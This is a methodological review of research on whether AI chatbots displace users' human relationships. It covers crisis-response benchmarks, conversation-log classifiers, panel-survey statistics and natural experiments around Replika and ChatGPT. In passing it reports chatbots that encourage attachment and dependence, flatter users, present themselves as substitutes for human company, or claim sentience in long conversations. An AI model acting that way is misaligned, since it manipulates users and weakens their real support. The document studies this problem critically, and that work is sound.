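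Even with perfect wording, respondents would have to guess how much contact they would have had without AI, which they can't observe. Suppose Marta used to have lunch with a colleague four times a month and now does so once because the colleague moved to another office. She spends the empty lunch hours with an AI assistant. She might sincerely say that AI replaced three lunches a month, though without it she would have eaten alone. Another user might see friends twice as often because a chatbot helped him with his shyness. He can only disagree that AI reduced his contact, which gives him the same score as someone whose social life hasn't changed.

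It is better to ask about AI use and human contact in separate questions, repeat both over time, and rely on the study's design to establish cause. The −0.11 is not a reliable estimate of displacement either. It comes from one survey, so it can't show whether anyone's contact has fallen. The question about how often people meet was also rough, and errors in the answers may have made the link look weaker than it is. People's own explanations are still useful for deciding what to measure. For example, if many users say they stopped asking colleagues for help, a follow-up study should count those requests.

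## Tests of model behaviour and analyses of conversation logs

Testing a model is much faster than surveying users, because one AI can play the user and another can grade the replies, whereas a questionnaire may take a year to show that someone has lost touch with a friend. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of about $220 per provider to run its test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Conversation logs are also quick to analyse and can cover millions of real chats. But tests and logs only capture what happens in a chat, and most protective factors lie outside it.

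### What current evaluations score

Tests built around mental health crises mostly count signs of danger and ignore what keeps people safe, a common complaint about evaluations of AI harm. VERA-MH simulates 100 users, 90 of them at some risk of suicide. An AI judge rates whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and kept within the limits of an AI. If the judge finds no risk, it marks every dimension "not relevant" and stops, so a user who is lonely but not suicidal would get no rating, even on guidance to human care.

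In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a safety layer from the company Sword Health in 662 simulated conversations. Psychologists judged whether users were at risk of harming themselves or others, whether the chatbot escalated properly, and whether it maintained rapport. The layer raised the estimated chance of proper escalation from 28% to 88% for one model and from 63% to 89% for another. The ratings don't cover whether the user has anyone to talk to the following week.

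The complaint applies less to other evaluations. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees wrote messages as fictional clients and coded the replies, noting among other things whether the model encouraged the client to seek support from others. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who become steadily more attached to a chatbot. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks replies to 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations, against nine rules about social behaviour.

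| Evaluation | Detecting danger | Quality of reply | Referral | Contact with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belli and colleagues | Suicide risk | Supportive, within AI's limits | Human care, if the user is at risk | Only through referral |
| Areias and colleagues | Harm to self or others | Rapport | Crisis resources | Not rated |
| Judd and colleagues | Naming the risk | Empathy, inviting more talk | A specific service | Encouraging the user to reach out |
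| Singh and colleagues | Not rated | Encouraging attachment or dependence | Not rated | Penalty for endorsing AI as a substitute |
| Huang and colleagues | Not rated | Flattery, human-like claims, prolonging the chat | Not rated | Penalty for posing as a replacement |

A model could pass all five tests and still leave its users with less human contact. Suppose Marta stops having lunch with her colleague because an assistant now answers her questions. The assistant's answers are correct and polite, it never flatters her or claims to be her friend, and she never sounds distressed, so no single conversation would lower its score. The lapsed friendship wouldn't lower it either, because VERA-MH judges each conversation independently and EUDAIMONIA excludes long-term interaction.

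EUDAIMONIA could also penalise a reply that helps the user. A chatbot that tells a shy user it is delighted he phoned his brother would break the rule against expressing emotion, even if that encouragement led him to phone again.

### What tests of protective behaviour have found

Huang and colleagues found that replies from 26 models broke the rule against replacing human relationships in 63% of checks. This figure doesn't measure how often models break the rule in ordinary conversations, because the researchers included only checks that at least one of three older models had failed. The rule is also broad, because a model breaks it by presenting itself as able to comfort a distressed user. VERA-MH rewards a supportive style, so a warm reply could score well on that test and still break this rule.

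Developers can evidently change this kind of behaviour. The failure rate of xAI's Grok models across all EUDAIMONIA checks fell from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months. Grok 4.7 also had the lowest failure rate on longer conversations that the researchers kept private, so its result doesn't just reflect training on the published questions.

Singh and colleagues ran 800 conversations with eight models. According to their main AI judge, six of the eight encouraged attachment and dependence more when the simulated user pushed for a closer relationship in every way than when the user didn't. But a second AI judge reached the opposite conclusion on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons. Although the two judges put conversations in a similar order overall (rank correlation 0.80), they used the low end of the scale differently, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than the size of any effect. Their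 agreement was only 0.49 on endorsing AI as a substitute for people, the item most relevant here.

CoMPASS also has limited ability to measure whether replies strengthen protective factors. Its best score, 0, is for keeping a boundary, so a cold refusal and a reply that helps someone plan dinner with a friend could score the same. The companionship benchmark *INTIMA* (2025) has separate codes for replies that suggest talking to a human and replies that present the chatbot as better than human company.

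In crisis tests by Judd and colleagues, the open-source model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as fictional clients disclosed more risk factors. A suicidal person might experience that as rejection, even if the reply contains a helpline number. But the result comes from one model, and the researchers note that it can't show how such replies affect people.

The same model can also behave differently in different products. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) gives the example of a user hurt in a fall down the stairs during an argument. Claude Sonnet 5 suggested talking to a trusted friend, relative or counsellor when used through the developer interface. In the voice app, it asked about injuries and safety but didn't suggest anyone to talk to. VERA-MH tests models through the developer interface, so its ratings may not describe what people hear in an app.

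"Talk to someone you trust" is also weak encouragement. A better reply might ask Marta whom she usually turns to and whether her sister is free tonight. None of the headline criteria in VERA-MH, CoMPASS or EUDAIMONIA covers whether a model asks who is already in the user's life.

### Can experts say which replies are good?

Researchers usually validate these tests by checking whether graders agree. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) does this for VERA-MH by comparing clinicians' ratings with each other and with those of AI judges. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

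By contrast, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found low agreement between experts. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies on eight factors, and their inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they had different ideas of good care, with one putting safety first and another caring more about keeping the person engaged.

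The two studies used different tasks and statistics, but the format of the questions probably explains much of the gap in agreement. VERA-MH asks graders narrow questions, mostly yes or no, which are easier to answer consistently than a question about overall quality. Agreement shows that graders apply the rules in the same way, but not that following the rules helps users. The psychiatrists couldn't know what helps users either, because the effects of a reply may take months to appear.

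### What training rewards

Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer for a workshop that the nonprofit Partnership on AI held in March 2026 with AI companies, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal crises. They treat strengthening protective factors as no less important than reducing risk, and argue that the two operate independently. They suggest that chatbots could support help-seeking, strengthen social connection, help people find words for coping, and guide them towards support offline.

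The primer also distinguishes a referral from a "warm handoff", in which a provider connects the patient directly to the next source of care. It cites research in which warm handoffs worked better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression or anxiety. According to the primer, no AI company was known to be connecting suicidal users directly to human support when it was written. The evaluations it reviews mostly test chatbots' replies in a crisis, so they can't show whether chatbots are doing any of the things hoped for in the primer.

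In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue that common training methods favour benefits that users notice immediately. People rate or compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the chatbot to write replies that the second model scores highly. A user who feels comforted at midnight can click a thumbs-up, but she has no button to click six months later, when she realises that she has stopped calling her sister. The researchers conclude that training captures companionship much more readily than the long-term health of relationships.

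This argument shows that training can miss damage to relationships, but not that training causes it. Training could also improve relationships without taking them into account. It would erode them only if the replies people like now also weakened their relationships later. Flattery may do this, but rehearsing a difficult conversation is also satisfying, and Denton and colleagues accept that it can make people more confident in the real one.

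Training may not need longer-term signals, because developers can write down a principle, such as encouraging users to keep up with their friends, and reward replies that follow it. Grok's improvement on EUDAIMONIA shows that replies can change quickly on measures that don't require following users for months. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that long-term signals have problems, because it is hard to attribute a change in someone's social life to a model and people disagree about what a good social life is. For example, someone content with two friends may not want an assistant that keeps encouraging them to make more.

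Developers can act before they have long-term data, as the reply argues, but they need that data to find out whether their principle works. Replacing it with a measure that is easier to collect could make things worse. Developers of many recommendation systems moved from counting clicks to measuring whether users kept coming back, and a chatbot trained on return visits might learn to encourage dependence.

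### What conversation logs contain

Analyses of conversation logs study real users instead of simulated ones. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them. An AI model checked each conversation for five broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If it found one, it answered related questions from a list of 20, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether the chatbot had used a pet name.

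Researchers from OpenAI and MIT studied the use of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in late 2024. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users had more emotional conversations, but even among the roughly 6,000 who mostly used English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional cues. A small group, which an average across all users would hide, triggered some of them in over half of their conversations.

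Phang and colleagues also followed power users over three months. For most of those active on at least 14 days, the share of conversations with emotional content stayed level or fell, but it rose for a minority. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused the rise.

The classifiers seem to capture something about how people relate to ChatGPT. Among the roughly 400 people with both survey answers and enough conversations in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often. But this correlation is not evidence about their friendships with other people. The survey also asked whether using ChatGPT had changed people's desire to interact with others, though people can't reliably judge such effects themselves.

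The main weakness for research on protective factors is that the classifiers' broad themes mostly concern distress and dependence. If Marta asked for help planning a trip with her choir, the conversation would probably match none of these themes, so the analysis would go no further. The classifiers would also miss her practical questions, which might be replacing lunches with a colleague.

Other log studies also focus on harm. Singh and colleagues describe one that sorted 35,390 excerpts from Replika conversations into six categories, including harassment and self-harm. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study of people who reported psychological harm, in which chatbots claimed to be sentient much more often in longer conversations. Such a sample can show how harmful conversations develop, but it leaves out people who benefited.

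*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) comes closer to measuring the loss of protective factors. Its codebook defines isolation as distance from one's social relationships that arises within the interaction with AI or worsens through it. A researcher applying the code strictly would need to know how isolated the person would have been without AI.

### A referral is not a visit

Suppose an assistant suggests that Marta call her sister. The log records the suggestion and perhaps her answer, "I'll ring her tomorrow", but not whether she calls. If she closes the app and calls at once, the log shows only that she stopped replying, just as it would if she had given up in frustration.

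The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues found no detectable link between an AI suggesting professional support and the user contacting a professional. Counting referrals in transcripts measures the model's behaviour but not whether users seek help. A fall in chatbot use is also ambiguous, because the user may have made friends, switched to another assistant or withdrawn from everyone.

### What would validate a score

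A score based on transcripts would be a useful proxy if it predicted later changes in users' measured support. One candidate is the share of replies to personal problems in which the model suggests a particular person to talk to. Researchers could measure users' support from people, excluding AI, at the start and six months later, then fit this equation:

support after six months = a + b·support at the start + c·score

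If c is clearly above zero, users whose assistants scored higher ended up with more support than others who started at the same level. If c is close to zero, the score may measure how the model behaves without predicting anything about its users' relationships. The result should also hold for new users and new models.

A positive c would still not prove that the suggestions helped, because users who have someone the model can suggest may keep their support anyway. Researchers can test whether the suggestions help by randomly assigning users to different versions of a model. Suppose three versions suggest a particular person in 10%, 40% and 70% of relevant replies. If users' average support then falls by two points, one point and zero respectively, the score is tracking something that matters for support. If it falls by one point in every group, a benchmark that ranks models on this score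 is not measuring protection. The versions should be as similar as possible in other ways, because a difference in warmth, for instance, could produce the same pattern.

None of the evaluations described here reports a test of this kind. *Living with AI Companions* used an AI to classify users' descriptions of their relationships with chatbots, and found that users who described companionship spent less time with people. But it measured both in the same survey and did not classify the chatbots' replies. The trial that accompanied the ChatGPT platform study came closer to such a test, since it combined classified conversations with measures of social contact before and after.

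Even a validated score could become invalid once developers train models to raise it. For example, a model could mention a friend or relative in every reply, and users would soon learn to skip that line. Researchers would need to repeat the validation as models change.

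## Surveys that follow users for months

Researchers can ask users about things a transcript can't show, such as whether they called a sister, and ask again four months later. Surveying the same people repeatedly shows who changed, and sometimes what changed first. But participants choose how much they use AI, so these surveys can't rule out every other cause of the change.

### What a single survey leaves open

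In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters. They scored each person's well-being from 1 to 7 using six questions about mood, life satisfaction, loneliness, belonging and support. An earlier version was called *The Rise of AI Companions*, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

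People who used the chatbots more intensively had higher well-being, by 0.27 for each unit of intensity. But the 11.8% who said companionship was their main reason for using them scored 0.48 lower than other people with the same intensity of use. (The paper calls these coefficients standardised, but its baseline values of about 4.6 suggest that well-being stayed on its original scale.)

Neither number shows how the chatbots affected users. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely to look for companionship from a chatbot. The positive link is just as ambiguous, because the intensity score partly reflects how proud people are of using chatbots, and cheerful people may be prouder of most things they do.

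The survey also contains the main evidence that heavy chatbot use might weaken buffering. Each unit of social network size went with 0.51 more well-being at average intensity of use, but only 0.40 more at one unit above average, an interaction of −0.11. This could mean that heavy use reduces the benefit of having friends. But the same interaction also means that each unit of intensity went with 0.36 more well-being among people whose networks were one unit smaller than average, and 0.14 more among people whose networks were one unit larger, as we would expect if chatbots compensated isolated people for what they lacked. The survey fits both explanations equally well.

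### Cross-lagged models

With two or more surveys, researchers can ask whether AI use predicts later loneliness among people who started out equally lonely. They can also ask whether loneliness predicts later AI use. The cross-lagged panel model does both at once:

loneliness now = a·loneliness before + b·AI use before + error

AI use now = c·AI use before + d·loneliness before + error

Here a and c measure how stable each score is, while b and d are the cross-lagged paths. If b is positive and d is zero, AI use came before a rise in loneliness and not the other way round. If both are positive, each may increase the other.

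Adjusting for one earlier score has the same weakness as matching users with non-users on that score. Suppose Marta and a neighbour are equally lonely in January, but Marta uses AI far more. If heavy users tend to be lonelier people, regression to the mean will probably leave Marta lonelier than her neighbour by May, and the difference will look like an effect of her AI use.

An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose AI use and loneliness have no effect on each other, but people's usual levels of the two have a correlation of 0.5. All other variation is random, and 70% of the variation in AI use comes from people's usual levels. The cross-lagged paths should be zero. In SD units, the model would instead give these:

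| Share of variation in loneliness scores that is stable | AI use → later loneliness | Loneliness → later AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.14 |

In *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) used simulations to demonstrate false results of this kind. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, found them very likely under realistic assumptions. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects*, a later preprint, tried the model on randomly chosen pairs of correlated variables from a large study, and the model almost always indicated causal effects.

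Hamaker and colleagues proposed splitting each score into parts first:

score = average for that survey + the person's usual difference from average + this survey's deviation

The person's usual difference is called a random intercept. The cross-lagged equations then use only the deviations:

loneliness deviation now = a·loneliness deviation before + b·AI use deviation before + error

AI use deviation now = c·AI use deviation before + d·loneliness deviation before + error

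The coefficient b now measures whether people become lonelier than usual *for them* after using AI more than usual *for them*, instead of comparing Marta with her neighbour. In the invented example, b and d would both be zero on average.

This method removes the influence of any stable difference between users that affects their scores equally in every survey. *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* points out that this includes differences nobody measured, such as lifelong shyness. The method doesn't remove the influence of causes that change between surveys. If Marta's divorce in March made her both lonelier and more reliant on an assistant, her increased loneliness could still look like an effect of AI.

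The method also needs more than two surveys, because two scores aren't enough to separate a person's usual level from a passing deviation. *Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis* gives three as the minimum. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* notes that with fewer than four, the results can be unstable in small samples.

*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* disputes Lucas's advice to use the random-intercept model by default. The model calls for particular care in research on erosion, because erosion is by definition lasting and the model can miss lasting changes. Suppose Marta had already lost a friend because of her AI use before the first survey, and both her heavy use and her smaller circle lasted all year. The model would treat both as usual for her and leave them out of b.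 A path near zero would then mean only that no further loss followed the ups and downs in her use.

### One year, two measures of loneliness

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the UK, US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Each time, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions.

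The study measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated from others people had felt over the same four months, and with a broader scale of their sense of social connection.

| Path from one survey to the next | Single question on isolation | Broader connection scale |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling lonelier or less connected → more social chatbot use | Yes | Yes |
| More social chatbot use → feeling lonelier or less connected | Yes | No significant path |

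If the researchers had used only the single question, they would have concluded that chatbot use and loneliness increase each other, whereas with only the scale they would have concluded that disconnected people turn to chatbots without detectable harm.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a feeling of isolation can shift within months, whereas the connection scale measures something closer to a person's settled view of themselves. If she is right, longer studies should eventually find either that connection falls too or that the isolation passes.

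The invented example suggests that Folk and Dunn's result could partly reflect stable differences between people, if any remained in their analysis. The example had no causal effect, yet a stable measure of loneliness produced the same pattern they found, with a sizeable path only from loneliness to AI use. A changeable measure produced false paths in both directions.

The two results may also not really differ. One path can be statistically significant and another not, even when their sizes are similar, so the right test is whether the difference between them is larger than chance would produce.

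The connection scale is more relevant to protective factors than the single question, since people can feel more isolated without losing any support. But the single question is about isolation from other people, which is an advantage because respondents can't easily count a chatbot as company.

The researchers also asked about major life events, which could have affected both chatbot use and loneliness. Breakups preceded a drop in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the link. But a list of events would miss a slow drift away from friends. Only 26% to 30% of participants used chatbots socially at any one survey, so the results depend heavily on a minority of the sample. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

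The finding that loneliness predicts later chatbot use is better supported, because it appeared with both measures. So at least some of the link between companionship use and low well-being in one-time surveys probably comes from lonelier people choosing to use chatbots.

### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. The team, which included most of the researchers from the one-time survey, measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they described the chatbots as companions, and how much they confided in them. The coefficients below are in standard deviations, and the well-being results adjust for initial well-being.

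| Link | Intensity | Companionship | Confiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at the start → use a year later | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Use at the start → well-being a year later | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Use and well-being, both a year later | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Use and time with people, both a year later | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| Time with people and well-being, both a year later | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

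The researchers conclude that people who used chatbots heavily tended to keep using them, and that continued use was associated with lower well-being. They also find the results consistent with displacement, because heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

Only the second row of the table links earlier use directly to later well-being, and none of its three coefficients is distinguishable from zero. The reported effect of sustained use comes from multiplying the first row by the third, which for intensity gives 0.42 × −0.08, or about −0.03. The 0.42 links answers given a year apart, but the −0.08 links two answers from the same survey. Someone who became depressed a month before the follow-up might have started using chatbots more because of it, and adjusting for how they felt a year earlier would not reveal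 this.

A check by the researchers fits this reading. They simulated people's chatbot use between the surveys by mixing the two reports in different proportions. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as the first report was given more weight. Simulated values can't replace actual surveys, but the check shows that the strength of the link depends on the follow-up answers.

The evidence for displacement is weaker still. The team asked about time with people only at follow-up, so the study can't show that anyone's time with others fell. Some users may have taken up chatbots because they had already spent little time with people for years. Statistical Horizons' *Getting the Lags Right* raises the general problem of how to tell which way an effect runs when a model lets one thing affect another at the same moment. The equation for time with people also doesn't adjust for well-being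 at the start, so unhappiness could have led both to more chatbot use and to less company.

The displacement path is modest even if its direction is right. Multiplying −0.17 by 0.14 gives about −0.02, so one SD more chatbot use would go with about 0.02 SD less well-being by this route. Part of the 0.14 may come from overlap between the measures, since three of the six well-being questions concern loneliness, belonging and support.

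One of those three questions is whether the respondent has people who give them support and encouragement. It is the closest the study comes to measuring a protective factor, and the team asked it both times. The average fell from 5.54 to 5.28 out of 7, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who came back. Analysing this question separately, among those 439 people, would show more about erosion than the combined well-being score does.

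The question about why people use chatbots also changed, which complicates the comparison over time. At the start, people chose one main reason, but at follow-up they rated companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity separately. Someone who came mainly for entertainment and partly for company would count as a non-companionship user at first and a partial companionship user later, even if their use hadn't changed. The figures in the table avoid this problem because they use people's own descriptions of their chatbots, which the team requested in the same words both times. With the reworded question, the link between companionship and well-being was also −0.06 but no longer statistically significant.

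The platform may also have changed during the surveys, which ran from September 2024 to May 2026. The researchers had no access to Character.AI's records of model updates or moderation rules. If an update made the characters duller, a fall in use would reflect the company's decision rather than a change in the users.

### Who came back, and the Heckman correction

Attrition was 62.9%, mostly because about 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them, and could not be contacted. More than nine in ten of the roughly 480 who could be contacted took part again.

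The follow-up under-represents heavier chatbot users and people with higher well-being. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each extra standard deviation in intensity of chatbot use at the start, and 27% lower for each extra standard deviation in well-being.

Researchers can adjust for differences they measured at the start between participants who stayed and those who left. Differences that developed during the year are a greater danger. Chatbots would look harmful if heavy users who were doing well found jobs and left Prolific, and safer than they are if the heavy users who left were doing badly.

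The Heckman correction tries to deal with this kind of hidden selection. In its two-step form, researchers first use people's initial answers to predict who will return:

chance of returning = Φ(z)

Here z is a weighted sum of a person's characteristics, and Φ converts it into a probability using the normal curve. Researchers then add a new term to the equation for the outcome:

outcome = usual predictors + h·λ + error, where λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

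Here φ is the height of the normal curve at z, and λ is called the inverse Mills ratio. λ is about 0.2 for a returner who had a 90% predicted chance of coming back, and about 1.8 for one who had a 10% chance. Someone who returned despite a low predicted chance probably had an unmeasured reason, such as unusual persistence or a lot of free time. If such reasons also affect the outcome, h will differ from zero and the extra term will absorb the bias.

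This correction works well only if some variable affects whether people return but does not otherwise affect the outcome. Without one, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumption of a normal curve. In *Living with AI Companions*, the best candidate is the number of tasks a person had previously completed on Prolific, which was the strongest predictor of returning. It may not meet the condition, because people who have completed thousands of online tasks may spend more of their days alone at a computer, which would directly affect how much time they spend with others.

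The λ term made no detectable difference to well-being, but it was clearly related to time with people (0.15 to 0.18), so the correction mattered most for the displacement path. That may be a problem, because the correction's key assumption is hardest to defend there. The researchers say the correction can't eliminate bias from unobserved factors or recover what the missing participants would have reported.

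### Follow-ups that found benefit or no lasting link

In *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), researchers followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and distinguished seven uses of ChatGPT, including conversation, advice, programming and translation. At a single point in time, people who used it more for questions and advice were lonelier, and that loneliness was linked to lower well-being. The researchers did not find this indirect link between use and well-being over the six months.

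The researchers suggest that the effects may be short-lived. An equally good explanation is that there was no effect and lonely people ask ChatGPT for advice more often. Six months may also have been too short for much to change.

Only programming use was associated with falling well-being over time, and loneliness did not explain the link. Programming help seems unlikely to be the most isolating use of a chatbot, though it might replace questions to colleagues. The result may also reflect stress at work, or it could easily be chance. If seven uses had no effect, testing each independently at the usual 5% threshold would still give a 30% chance of at least one significant result.

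Hu's semester-long study surveyed Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart, and found signs of both benefit and harm. Students who felt more supported by AI at the second survey were less lonely at the third (−0.17), after adjustment for earlier loneliness. In raw scores, one SD more support from AI went with about 0.9 points less loneliness on a scale from 8 to 32. The same association from the first survey to the second was only −0.04 and could be due to chance.

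Feeling supported by AI also predicted more anxiety about social situations eight weeks later, by 0.16 in both intervals, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. The indirect effect through anxiety on greater loneliness was 0.04 over the semester. Students may become more anxious about people as they get used to an undemanding chatbot, or anxious students may be more likely to come to value it.

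Several problems call for caution about these numbers. Hu tried a random-intercept model, but it did not produce a stable solution, so the results come from the ordinary model, which tends to generate false paths. The −0.17 was only −0.09 before the model adjusted for depression and support from people. Support from people at the start barely predicted loneliness at the second survey (−0.05) but strongly predicted it at the third (−0.45), which is hard to explain. The depression figures also look inconsistent. Average scores were nearly identical at the second and third surveys, with a similar spread, yet the share of students above the cut-off rose from 55% to 73%.

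Among students with plenty of support from people, feeling supported by AI predicted less loneliness (−0.29), but among those with little, it predicted almost no difference (−0.02). This is the reverse of what the compensation view predicts, and it would mean that AI helps most when people already have someone to turn to. In the Character.AI survey, by contrast, intensive use was most strongly linked to well-being among people with small networks. Both patterns could be real, because feeling supported by a chatbot is different from using it intensively. It is still unclear from surveys whether isolated people gain the most from AI or the least.

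## Comparisons around first use, product changes and loss of access

Researchers using repeated surveys struggle to separate the effect of AI use from that of a divorce or a new job between rounds. They can do better when AI use changes on a known date, such as the day a company alters or withdraws a chatbot, by comparing the people affected with similar people who were not.

### Difference-in-differences

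effect = (change among affected users) − (change among similar unaffected users)

Suppose a company adds a companion feature for some of its users. Over six months, their average weekly contacts with other people fall from 10 to 8, while those of similar users without the feature fall from 10 to 9. The estimated effect is (8 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −1, or one lost contact a week. Researchers who studied only the first group would have attributed both lost contacts to the feature, though one probably had another cause, such as the onset of winter.

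The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the feature. If the affected users had just left university, they might have lost two contacts anyway, in which case the true effect would be zero. Researchers can't test the assumption directly, but they can check whether the two groups changed at similar rates before the event.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared monthly posts in 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice, for example on law or personal finance, with posts in 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, advice posts rose by 5.1% relative to hobby posts, and the confidence interval excluded any fall larger than 3.4%. Most earlier studies of Reddit and the programming site Stack Overflow had reported falls of 8% to 25%.

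The researchers then repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. For the advice communities, these placebo estimates averaged close to zero. But communities where people ask questions out of curiosity had already been losing about 18% of their posts a year relative to hobby communities, so their 18.3% fall after ChatGPT's launch looks like a continuation of that trend.

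The result for emotional support communities, such as those for grief and suicidal thoughts, is harder to interpret. Their posts fell by about 2% relative to hobby posts after the launch. The placebo estimates averaged a rise of 11%, so people might have turned to ChatGPT instead of posting. However, those estimates ranged from −17% to +27%, so a change of −2% is not unusual.

This is good evidence that early ChatGPT use did not cause a large drop in requests for factual advice from strangers online. It doesn't show whether people asked their friends less. The researchers also estimated that by 2024–25 the share of AI-written posts had risen only two to three percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities, probably too little to hide a large drop.

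By contrast, *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026) reports that such posts declined in late 2025 and speculates that AI may be the reason. The study has no comparison group, so a change in Reddit could equally explain the decline.

### Before and after a first post about Replika

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* applies difference-in-differences to individuals. The researchers identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the largest Replika forum between January 2023 and February 2025. They took each person's first post or comment in any Replika forum as the starting date and collected their Reddit activity from the year before and the year after.

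The researchers used propensity score matching to find similar people. A statistical model estimated each person's chance of belonging to the Replika group from their earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress. The researchers then compared people with similar estimated chances. The matched sample contained 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 users of other AI assistants and 6,770 people who had not posted about AI assistants.

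The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between Replika users and each comparison group. Asterisks mark differences that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Measure | Against users of other AI | Against people who didn't post about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.19* | +0.14* |
| Suicidal thoughts | +0.12* | +0.19* |
| Depression | −0.04 | +0.18* |
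| Anxiety | −0.18* | +0.09 |
| Interpersonal focus | +0.29* | +0.21* |
| Replies to others per original post | −0.13* | +0.12* |
| Words about social context | +0.08 | 0.00 |

The difference-in-differences regressions also showed increases in language about loneliness, suicidal thoughts and depression relative to both groups. They did not confirm the apparent improvement in anxiety. The researchers count greater interpersonal focus and higher readability scores as gains, although a higher score on their readability index means the text is harder to read.

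The loneliness result depends heavily on the assumption of parallel trends. On the study's measure of change, loneliness stayed almost the same among Replika users (+0.03) but fell among users of other AI (−0.47) and people who didn't post about AI (−0.30). These figures suggest harm from Replika only if its users would otherwise have become less lonely too. The researchers checked the earlier trends by looking at smoothed graphs, which is a much weaker test than using 66 placebo dates.

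The date people started using Replika is also doubtful, because they can use it for years before posting about it. The sample begins just before February 2023, when Replika removed a popular feature and its forums filled with upset users. Some people who seemed to be new to Replika may have been long-time users mourning the change.

Language is also a poor measure of support. The loneliness classifier was about 90% accurate on test posts, but loneliness is much rarer in real posts than in the test set. If one post in 100 expressed loneliness and the classifier was right 90% of the time for both kinds of post, it would flag 9 lonely posts and 99 others in every 1,000. If the error rate were constant, the errors would cancel out when the groups were compared, but the rate could increase when someone starts writing about a companion. Likewise, a post saying that "she" cheered the writer up could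 count as interpersonal even if "she" is a Replika.

None of these measures records how many people the user could call. Replying to others on Reddit comes closest, and it fell relative to one group and rose relative to the other. Even an increase in suicidal language could mean either that someone is in more distress or that they have become more willing to ask for help. In one of the study's 18 interviews, a participant recalled that the chatbot had suggested looking for more people, "but then there was no one with me".

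### When a companion changes overnight

In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could see sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users worldwide. Users did not choose when this happened, so their circumstances cannot explain its timing.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. The share of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts). To check for seasonal patterns, they compared these months with the same period in 2022. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 but fell by one point in 2022.

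The researchers say this part of their work cannot establish causation. The timing still makes it very likely that the update caused the outcry, especially as many users blamed it directly. But the researchers analysed posts rather than users, and the total number of posts quadrupled, so the figures can't show what share of users became distressed, or for how long.

An experiment by the same team supports a causal link, at least for the feelings people expect to have. Users of AI companions imagined an update to their companion. Those who imagined it turning cold rated how much they would mourn it at 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 when nothing changed. The rating fell to 39 when the scenario included an option to restore the old companion.

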